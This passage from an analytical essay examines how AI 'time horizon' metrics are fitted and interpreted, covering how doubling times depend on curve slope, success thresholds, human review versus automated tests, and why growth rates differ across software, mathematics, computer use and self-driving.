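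Across all the models, 60% of answers succeeded, and at that average, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70%. It rose about as quickly on shorter and longer tasks.

Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in which AI improves gradually across tasks of all lengths. They contrast it with a crashing wave, in which models quickly go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on tasks of a certain length. They expect success rates of 88–97% on most of the tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, and regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. They think workers and governments have several years to adapt, but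 that few kinds of text-based work will be unaffected.

Extrapolating the horizon from the same fitted equation gives a very different impression. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on 60% of tasks about an hour and a half long. If the task length at which they succeed 60% of the time doubled every 2.7 months, it would double about 25 times by the start of 2030 and exceed 20,000 years of full-time work. Success on hour-and-a-half tasks would rise to about 94% by then.

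Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They point out that a small upward shift in a nearly flat curve would produce an extremely short doubling time with almost no additional automation.

### How sensitive the doubling time is to the slope

When the slope is this small, details of the survey can change the doubling time considerably. The slope was 0.11 in the first wave, which showed the five answers in a fixed order, 0.07 after the researchers randomised the order, and 0.05 in an analysis that compared tasks only within the same occupation. If success improved by 0.41 log-odds a year in each case, the doubling times would be 3.2, 2.1 and 1.5 months.

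The slope also varies between job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations. Performance in most families improved by similar amounts between older and newer models, so the table applies the same yearly gain of 0.41 to all of them. The doubling times therefore illustrate the formula and are not separate measurements.

| Job family | Success rate | Slope | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
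| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 0.12 | 3.4 months |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 0.10 | 3.0 months |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.09 | 2.5 months |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 0.04 | 1.2 months |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 0.02 | No reliable slope |
| Legal | 49.8% | −0.02 | No reliable slope |

The horizon in office support would appear to grow twice as fast as in computing, even though success improved equally fast in both. In half of the 22 job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models do about as well on long tasks as on short ones in those families, so a horizon has little meaning there. A flat curve can also occur where AI does poorly, as in legal work, which had the lowest success rate of any family.

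### Why the curve is so flat

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data to see whether their method explained the difference in slope. They got a slope of 0.33, about four times the 0.08 they found across all their own models. The 0.33 is below METR's usual 0.6, probably because the refit combined models of very different ability. At most task lengths, some of these models nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail, which flattens the average curve. In Mertens and colleagues' own data, the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than the combined one, so individual models' slopes probably differ by closer to sixfold between the two datasets.

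Very short tasks don't explain the difference either. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data reduced the refitted slope only from 0.33 to 0.30.

Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, since no one timed the work. In a simulation, random errors reduced a slope like the one in METR's data to the one in the survey only when the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. Workers may also have made systematic errors, such as giving the time for a whole job, including research already supplied in the example. But such errors would explain a fourfold gap in slope only if each true doubling in task length appeared as four doublings in the estimates.

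Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more important reason. METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, while many of theirs can be done in several acceptable ways. The field of work seems to matter less, because even their computer and mathematical tasks had a slope of only 0.09.

The survey's format may also remove much of what makes long tasks difficult for AI. A model had to write one short answer from information it already had, without finding files, running software, or discovering halfway through that an earlier step was wrong. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out this kind of work. A 20-hour engineering job reduced to 150 words may no longer contain the steps at which an AI agent would usually fail.

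The word limit is less likely to be the cause. Mertens and colleagues note that if it had hurt answers to longer tasks most, it would have made the curve steeper. In any case, 84% of answers were under 600 words.

### What log-odds leave out

In the statistical model that Mertens and colleagues use to justify their curve, success depends on an AI model's ability, the demands of the task, and a random element. A larger random element shrinks the slope and the yearly gain in log-odds by the same factor, so the doubling time does not change. The sixfold difference in log-odds therefore does not prove that AI's underlying ability improved six times more slowly on text-based work.

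If noise in METR's results halved the slope from 0.58 to 0.29, the yearly gain would also halve, from 2.4 log-odds to 1.2, but the horizon would still double every 89 days. People's judgements of open-ended answers are probably noisier than automated software tests. If two workers would often disagree about the same answer, some of the apparent slowness in Mertens and colleagues' data comes from the ratings. Having a second worker rate some of the answers would show how much.

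Someone who wants to know how often a worker will accept an AI's answer therefore needs the change in the success rate. The doubling time is less affected by noisy judgements, but it is a poor guide to acceptance when the curve is flat.

There may also be no scale on which equal steps always represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmarks may only show which of two models is better, not by how much. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate would be transformative, and raising it further would matter less than achieving it. This objection applies to log-odds as well as to time horizons, so comparing log-odds shows how much the doubling time depends on the slope but not how valuable the improvement is.

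### When length does not predict difficulty

In its comparison of nine benchmarks, METR considered a horizon meaningful only if the slope was at least 0.25, meaning that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by at least 1.28. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it fell below this slope.

The slopes in Mertens and colleagues' study are far below the cut-off. The steepest slope for any job family is 0.12. By METR's standard, human time is too weakly related to success in these data for a time horizon or its doubling time to be informative.

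Passing the check does not make two doubling times comparable. Slopes of 0.25 and 0.6 both pass, but for the same gain in log-odds, the horizon doubles 2.4 times as fast at 0.25 as at 0.6.

Questions about videos are the clearest failure. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14, without correcting for lucky guesses. METR estimated that success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That estimate extends a shallow curve far beyond the data, so a small change in the success rates would change it a lot.

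METR also checked whether long videos contained a lot of irrelevant material. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video is needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that longer videos do not require more steps of reasoning. It also notes that people can skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long the task takes a person.

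On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to a job's price, which is another measure of task size. METR had expected a relationship because the jobs resemble the tasks in other software benchmarks. It concluded that a horizon measured in dollars would probably not be meaningful for SWE-Lancer.

The relationship between human time and model success can also disappear as models improve. In GPQA Diamond, science questions that took humans longer appeared harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but human time had little relation to the success of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its few failures may come from faulty or unusual questions, regardless of how long they take humans. A slope estimated from earlier models can therefore be wrong for the newest ones. On METR's own software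 suite, however, the slope was similar for weak and strong models in mid-2025.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

A suite can pass METR's check overall and still have a range in which task length hardly matters. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found such a range in TH1.1, from two to 30 minutes.

Their method uses one flexible curve for all the AI systems to convert human time into difficulty. The fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. It also allows for similarities within task families.

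It also treats repeated attempts at the same task as partly redundant. If attempts were independent, METR's usual curve would imply that a model gets the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so running a model eight times on one task gives much less information than running it once on eight different tasks.

Fithian and Nguyen tested the new curves on task families they had left out of the fit. The estimates were more accurate than those from METR's curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were nearly identical.

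If the slope varies with task length, the doubling time depends on the slope near the model's current horizon. Suppose models gain 0.2 log-odds a month, and the slope is an illustrative 0.1 between two and 30 minutes and 0.6 above that. The horizon would go from two minutes to 30 in about two months. The next 15-fold increase, from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours, would take nearly 12 months. Progress would seem to have slowed sharply to anyone who looked only at the horizon, although the models had improved at a constant rate.

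METR's published trend does not show this sudden jump and slowdown. Fithian and Nguyen explain this by comparing METR's horizons with a direct measure of each AI system's ability, estimated in log-odds from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these ability estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and much more closely than Fithian and Nguyen's corrected horizons did. METR's straight line averages over the whole range of task lengths, so the flat stretch has little effect on it.

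The flat stretch is therefore probably not why METR's doubling time is short. The doubling time can be read as a fairly steady rise in ability on this suite, expressed in human time. Individual horizons in the affected range are less reliable, and some corrected values fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

The same problem could occur among longer tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty to continue beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 and 200 hours were about equally difficult for AI, the horizon could grow fivefold with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rose more steeply, the doubling time would lengthen even if ability kept improving at the same rate. A suite with longer tasks, such as TH2, needs its own check of how difficulty rises with length.

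### Refitting METR's data

In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made growth look faster. It had used regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme estimates, in a way that discouraged steep slopes. This tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. METR published the doubling times of 131 and 89 days in January, before the correction, so both are probably a few days too short.

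The usual curve has another weakness, which METR has not fully removed. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Models do occasionally fail such tasks, and each failure counts heavily against a steep curve in the fit. The fitted curve is therefore shallower and crosses 50% at a longer human time.

To measure this effect, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, because without the failures on easy tasks the curve could become steeper and fit the long tasks more closely.

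METR then tried other curves. One gave all models the same slope, and another capped the success rate at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task would be less surprising. Others used different S-shapes or smoothed the success rates without assuming a particular shape. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and most of them gave a shorter horizon than the usual curve. Other models' horizons generally changed less.

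METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each model's results on it. The curve with a shared slope predicted best. Each model has only a few long tasks, so fitting a separate slope for each one apparently adds more error than useful detail.

With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about eight hours and 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. If earlier models' horizons stayed the same, the doubling time between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would rise from 4.6 months to 4.9. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released less than nine months apart, it would rise from 3.0 months to 3.7. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on a three-year trend but can noticeably change a recent one.

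This reduction largely overlaps with the one for errors in human times. Adjusting for those errors shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% with the usual curve but by only 6% with a shared slope, and the two adjusted horizons were within 15 minutes of each other. Applying both reductions in full to the 12-hour figure would therefore count much of the same error twice.

The differences between curves are also much smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. But a shared slope makes growth rates easier to interpret, because readers can then use a single published number to convert any doubling time on the suite into log-odds.

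## Choosing the success threshold and the quality standard

A 50% success rate is a convenient threshold, but anyone who hands work to an AI system without checking the result needs it to succeed far more often. Raising the threshold always shortens the horizon, but it changes the growth rate only if the success curve isn't straight or changes shape between generations of models.

### Horizons at other thresholds

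On METR's success curve, the number of doublings between the 50% horizon and any other is the threshold's log-odds divided by the slope:

horizon at threshold *p* = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(log-odds of *p* / slope)

An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon lies 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, so it is about five times shorter. The 95% horizon is 30 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, a 95% horizon of eight minutes and a 99% horizon of 71 seconds.

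These ratios depend heavily on the slope. At a slope of 0.4, the 80% horizon is 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is nearly 3,000 times shorter. At the slope of 0.093 that Mertens and colleagues found for text-based work, even the 80% horizon would be about 30,000 times shorter.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short and hard to time, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Even with 100 suitable tasks, a model that succeeds 99% of the time would have a 37% chance of solving them all and looking perfect. If a mistake in the instructions made one of the 100 tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 99%.

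A 99% horizon therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. One alternative curve that METR tried caps success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. In the four-hour example, the cap would cut the 99% horizon from 71 seconds to 32 and leave the 80% horizon almost unchanged. A model that fails 1.5% of even the easiest tasks has no 99% horizon.

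The 80% horizon is supported by better data, though fitting other reasonable curves can double it for recent models. Errors in the human times also tend to shorten it. If the recorded time for a long task is too short, a model's failure on it counts as a failure on an easy task. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Removing the public tasks also changed 80% horizons more than 50% horizons.

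### When the threshold changes the growth rate

If every model's curve has the same slope, all the horizons grow together, and every threshold gives the same doubling time. If the slope changes, the growth at a higher threshold is:

doublings at *p* = doublings at 50% + log-odds of *p* × (1/old slope − 1/new slope)

Take a 50% horizon that doubles every four months for two years, or six times in all. If the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the 80% horizon gains another 1.39 × (1/0.6 − 1/0.8), or about 0.58 doublings. It doubles 6.58 times in 24 months, once every 3.65 months. If the curves become flatter instead, reliability falls behind:

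| Slope over the two years | Doubling time at 50% | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 throughout | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| From 0.6 to 0.8 | 4.0 months | 3.65 months | 3.0 months |
| From 0.6 to 0.4 | 4.0 months | 5.0 months | 11.1 months |

The effect is larger over shorter periods. If the slope fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in one year instead of two, the doubling time at 80% would be 6.5 months.

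A bend in the curve can make the 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates even if the curve keeps its shape. Suppose the slope is 0.1 between two and 30 minutes of human time, the flat stretch that Fithian found, and 0.6 elsewhere. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of only 76 seconds, because it would reach 80% success only on tasks shorter than those in the flat stretch. When the 50% horizon had grown fourfold, to four hours, the 80% horizon would have grown 38-fold, to 48 minutes.

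The real curve probably bends less sharply than this, but the problem affects METR's published 80% horizons for 2025, several of which lie between two and 30 minutes.

### Measured growth at 50% and 80%

METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar and expects the same at higher thresholds. Recent models fit this description less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 and o3. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March 2026 analysis, which implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

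| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | About 70 minutes | 10 | 0.41 |

Opus 4.6 has a much flatter curve than o3 and GPT-5. The comparison mixes suites, since METR measured the two earlier models on TH1 and Opus 4.6 on TH1.1. METR also corrected its fitting mistake before producing the Opus 4.6 figures. The same correction would make the o3 and GPT-5 curves steeper, so it would probably widen the difference.

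How much slower the 80% horizon has grown depends on how one analyses METR's data for Opus 4.6. The doubling times below cover the nearly ten months between o3 and Opus 4.6, and each row uses the same o3 figures.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doubling time at 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 3.3 months | 5.4 months |
| Its own curve, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 76 minutes | 4.2 months | 5.0 months |
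| Slope shared by all models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes | 4.0 months | 4.3 months |

With the usual method, reliability appears to lag well behind. Most of the difference disappears with a shared slope, but that doesn't settle the question, because a shared slope forces every threshold to have the same growth rate. (The last row still shows a small difference only because the o3 figures come from o3's own curve.) Separate slopes predicted held-out results less well, so there is probably too little data to show whether the curves are becoming flatter.

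AISI's calculation from METR's data also suggests slower growth at 80%, with a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's figure at 50% is 2.9 months for models since 2024, though the periods don't match exactly. In cybersecurity, AISI's 4.7 months at 80% can't be compared cleanly with the Lyptus study's 5.7 months at 50%, because the two used different tasks. A forecaster who needs an 80% rate for software over the past year should allow for a doubling time from about four months to more than five.

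The threshold can also change which model is best. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 110 minutes, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon. A trend through the best models at each date can therefore include different models at 50% and 80%.

Confusing the 50% and 80% thresholds can make a forecast look more accurate than it was. A commenter on tdo's figures pointed out that one curve in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of more than five hours on TH1.1, but with METR's shared slope of 0.58, its 80% horizon would have been only about an hour.

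### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. Suppose every minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same small risk of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of work as long as the 50% horizon, much as a radioactive substance decays with a fixed half-life:

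chance of success = 2^(−human time / 50% horizon)

Under Ord's model, an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed on 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve, with a slope of 0.6, gives 23% for 16-hour tasks. On short tasks, Ord's model predicts higher reliability than METR's curve. In Ord's model, the horizon at threshold *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by log₂(1/*p*), so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

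Under this model, halving the risk of failure per minute doubles the horizon at every threshold, so the growth rate doesn't depend on the threshold. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 99% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon after about two years. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability on tasks of the same length takes another 13 months.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of curve in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* from the way language models produce text. If each token has the same independent chance of being wrong, the chance of a fully correct answer falls exponentially with its length. They calculate that, under a well-known scaling law, halving the error rate would take about 90 times as much training computation. Three halvings a year would require training computation to grow roughly 700,000-fold each year, far beyond any real increase, so this mechanism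 alone cannot explain how fast horizons have grown.

METR's data fit Ord's constant-risk model poorly. Based on the 50% horizons, the model predicts 80% horizons of 30 minutes for o3, 44 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly four hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The measured values are 20, 25 and about 70 minutes. All three AI systems fail short tasks more often than the model predicts.

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive, relaxes the assumption with one extra number, *k*:

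chance of success = 2^(−(human time / 50% horizon)^*k*)

This is Ord's model when *k* is 1, but with *k* below 1 the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data, and METR later included it in its own comparison. With an adjustment for errors in human times, the Weibull curve gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes, which imply a *k* of about 0.66.

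The Weibull curve predicted METR's held-out results about as well as the separate logistic curves did, so the data give little reason to prefer either. But the two kinds of curve give considerably different 99% horizons. The table compares the curves for a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, with *k* set to 0.71 so that they agree at 80%.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
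| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 48 minutes | 8 minutes | 71 seconds |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 48 minutes | 7 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.71 | 48 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Constant risk | 77 minutes | 18 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Three curves that agree on the 50% and 80% horizons differ more than twofold on the 99% horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the curves differ by about five months on when a model reaches a given 99% horizon.

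A *k* below 1 can mean that an AI agent's risk of failure falls as it works, but it can also appear when the risk is constant within each task and differs between tasks. METR's data can't separate the two explanations, because METR compares tasks of different lengths and does not record at which minute an attempt went wrong. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The 50% horizon across all the tasks is then three hours and the 80% horizon is 40 minutes. The ratio between them is 4.5, almost the same as o3's, even though every task follows Ord's model.

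Repeated attempts at the same tasks suggest that success depends heavily on the task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. If every attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, all eight attempts would have the same result on fewer than one task in 100. Most of these failures therefore come from tasks the model can't do, and relatively few from chance errors that build up during a task. Someone who needs 99% reliability may gain more by finding out which kinds of task a model always solves than by giving it only very short ones.

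### Passing a test and being accepted

Evaluators also choose what counts as success. A maintainer reviewing code or a manager reading a report may reject work that would pass an automatic test. In follow-up work, METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole.

In that study, from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR found that none of the passing code it reviewed was ready to merge into the project. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and low code quality.

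METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study, in which maintainers of three projects reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of a set of human-written solutions that had been merged. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work after review, as human developers normally would, so the result does not show that they were incapable of producing acceptable code.

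The effect of human review on the horizon depends on which solutions reviewers reject. If they reject half of the passing solutions at every task length, acceptance never rises above 50%, and there is no 50% horizon. If review instead lowers the log-odds of success by 1.2 on every task, and the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the horizon shrinks to a quarter of its length but its doubling time stays the same.

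Requiring accepted work instead of passing tests changes the measured growth rate only if the gap between passing and acceptance changes over time. Suppose the horizon for passing tests doubles every four months for two years. If the gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.6 log-odds over that period, the horizon for accepted work doubles seven times instead of six, or once every 3.4 months. If the gap grows from 1.2 to 1.8, that horizon doubles five times, or once every 4.8 months.

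In METR's larger study, the rate at which maintainers would accept solutions rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the rate at which solutions passed the tests, though METR considered this result only suggestive. A difference in percentage points need not mean that the horizons grew at different rates. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, its log-odds increase by 1.25. The same increase would raise an acceptance rate of 13% to 34%, a gain of 21 points instead of 30, even though both horizons have grown by the same factor. No published result yet clearly shows that the gap in log-odds is widening or closing.

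Data from inside AI companies suggest a much larger gap between test results and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The extrapolated 80% horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam reconstructed the extrapolations from general capability scores, so these ratios do not compare two direct measurements.

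An 80% threshold can exaggerate such a gap. Naam addresses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, success can't exceed 85%. With a slope of 0.6, that limit would shorten the 50% horizon by about a third but the 80% horizon by about four fifths. A constant share of impossible tasks would not change the doubling time.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is the most direct evidence so far that growth on real work may be slower. But at four months per doubling, the horizon would have doubled only once in that time, so a twofold error in either month's figure could hide all of the growth.

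## Why some kinds of work improve faster

Some differences between measured growth rates come from how they were measured, and only the rest need another explanation. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 changed METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a factor of 1.26. A larger token budget made AISI's cybersecurity trend about 1.6 times as steep. When ErnestScribbler varied the human task times, doubling times changed by less than 10%. If effects of these sizes all went in the same direction, together they would change a doubling time by a factor of about 2.2.

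Tesla's doubling time of 20 months is 4.7 times METR's figure for software since 2023, so at least part of the difference is probably real. Growth in mathematics is faster by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, which is small enough for measurement effects to explain. Computer use has a much shorter horizon than software, but nobody has shown that it improves more slowly. AI is clearly weaker at open-ended work, which has no simple test of success, and researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing.

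### Results that a program can check

The most common explanation is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when scoring takes little time or effort. A software test that takes ten seconds gives 360 scores an hour on a single machine. An expert might spend that hour judging one research proposal, and it could take months to find out whether the idea was good.

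If this is the main cause, checkable work should have longer horizons, and those horizons should have grown faster once companies began using reinforcement learning heavily. Open-ended work will improve after a delay if most of the skill gained on checkable work carries over, but will fall further behind with each round of training if little does.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. It warns that progress may not have accelerated on work without such checks. Progress on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems, did not accelerate in the same way. A program can score these problems too, but the models have no access to external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. Automatic checking may therefore not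 be enough to speed up progress unless companies also train models on that kind of work. The evidence is thin, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In the survey of text-based work by Mertens and colleagues, AI improved by similar amounts in most job families. If the field of work determined the rate of improvement, AI should have improved more in computing and mathematics than in the others. But people were judging short written answers in every field, so the form of the task may matter more than the occupation it comes from.

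Some of the fast growth could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. When reinforcement learning is 1% of the budget, a company can expand it tenfold by raising total spending 9%. At 50%, the same expansion would require five and a half times the total budget. The doubling time reported in November 2026 still implies tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not shown up yet. But the tasks have changed since the prediction, and a trend fitted over several years would barely reflect a slowdown in the last few months.

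### Where developers direct their attention

The choice of benchmarks can make AI progress look faster and more uniform than it is. METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one to two years. If a developer writes tasks eight times as long as the current horizon, but only when models are likely to reach them within two years, the horizon must double three times in that period. The developer will therefore build benchmarks only in domains where the horizon is likely to double every eight months or faster. A domain with a doubling time of 20 months would need five years, so this developer would not build a benchmark for it.

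This kind of selection determines which growth rates people publish without changing how fast AI actually improves. In METR's comparison of domains, self-driving was the only one whose data did not come from a benchmark and the only one with clearly slow growth. That is a single case, but it is what selection would produce.

Attention can also be a real cause of progress. AI companies collect data and build practice tasks for the work they most want their models to do. When a domain starts to receive this effort, its horizon should jump, then grow quickly for as long as the effort keeps increasing. Programming and mathematics have had both the attention and the automatic checks, as Epoch AI points out, so we can't tell from their fast growth which matters more.

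Cybersecurity may help a little to separate the effect of automatic checking from the effect of targeted training. A program can check whether a simulated attack worked, but at least one company may have held back from training its models to hack. Time horizons on cybersecurity tasks have still grown about as fast as those on software tasks since late 2024. If this speculation about training is right, general programming skill carries over to hacking without much training specific to it.

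AI companies have strong reasons to want models that can choose good research directions, since these would speed up the companies' own work. But research judgement is hard to score, and models are still worse than people on several tests of it. A strong incentive to improve a skill is apparently not enough when there is no good way to train it.

### Tools and interfaces

An AI system may understand a task and still fail because it can't operate the software. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a test of ordinary computer use, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined, according to METR.

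Eliminating click errors could lengthen the computer-use horizon considerably. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of tasks of similar length, and three quarters of its failures come from clicks. Perfect clicking would raise its score to at most 85%, since some of those attempts would have failed later for other reasons. That gain of 2.1 log-odds, with a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, would make the horizon about 12 times as long. Software horizons were roughly 50 times as long as those for computer use, so even this generous estimate leaves about a fourfold gap.

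Results on WebArena, a test of using websites, also suggest that click errors are only part of the reason for short horizons in computer use. Models on WebArena can read a page's structure as text instead of finding buttons in an image, but their horizon was still far shorter than in software. METR notes that click errors might not explain this gap.

A bad interface mainly lowers the task horizon rather than slowing its growth. Fixing the interface raises the horizon once, which looks like very fast growth while the fix is taking effect. Afterwards, the horizon should grow at the rate the underlying skills improve. METR's rough estimate of a steady two-year lag behind software fits this explanation. Many OSWorld 2.0 tasks of under half an hour remained hard for AI agents, which suggests that better tools had not removed the interface problem by 2026.

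### Physical work and rare failures

Physical work shows a similar gap in level. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while its horizon on METR's original software tasks was 60 to 80 times as long. One model's result is not enough to estimate how fast horizons for physical work are changing.

Measured growth in self-driving has been slow, even though a disengagement gives developers clear, immediate feedback that something went wrong. The difficulty is that developers can't let a car fail thousands of times on a public road, as they can with a program. Simulation helps, but only with situations it reproduces well.

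Failures also become harder to study as they become rarer. Estimating a failure rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, which means 100 hours of driving for a self-driving car that fails once an hour and 100,000 hours for one that fails once every 1,000 hours. Each time the horizon doubles, developers need twice as much driving to judge equally well whether the next change helped.

On this account, growth should slow as a system gets more reliable, unless the amount of driving keeps up. METR found no such slowdown in Tesla's data, possibly because a growing number of cars supplied the extra driving. At a doubling time of 20 months, the fleet's total driving would have to grow by about 50% a year to keep the number of failures constant.

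Long software tasks could have the same problem. If an AI agent needs a full day to attempt a project that takes a person several weeks, developers get only one score per agent per day, no matter how quickly a program can check the finished work. Software's advantage from automatic scoring may therefore shrink as horizons grow.

### METR's judgement tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them in its summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

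In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, which is hard to reconcile with METR's description if the bar means usefulness. METR's own wording is the better guide, and it places the newer models at about the minimum standard. It doesn't support the claim that models can't do the task at all, or the claim that METR could now leave the work to them.

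In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning when no calculation or experiment settles the question. AI companies would like to use a similar skill in training, because a model that could reliably judge open-ended work could supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

The evaluation-design result is evidence of improvement, but it isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. A small improvement can move a model past a grading threshold, so the difference between two grades doesn't show how much performance improved. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

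In June, METR (2026) had seen the same contrast in a single model, Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

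Few tests of this kind exist so far. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR's own small set of additional tests included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and LMCA, a test of conceptual reasoning.

### Two tests of research taste

Researchers often use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. Two similarly named tests from 2026 give very different impressions of it.

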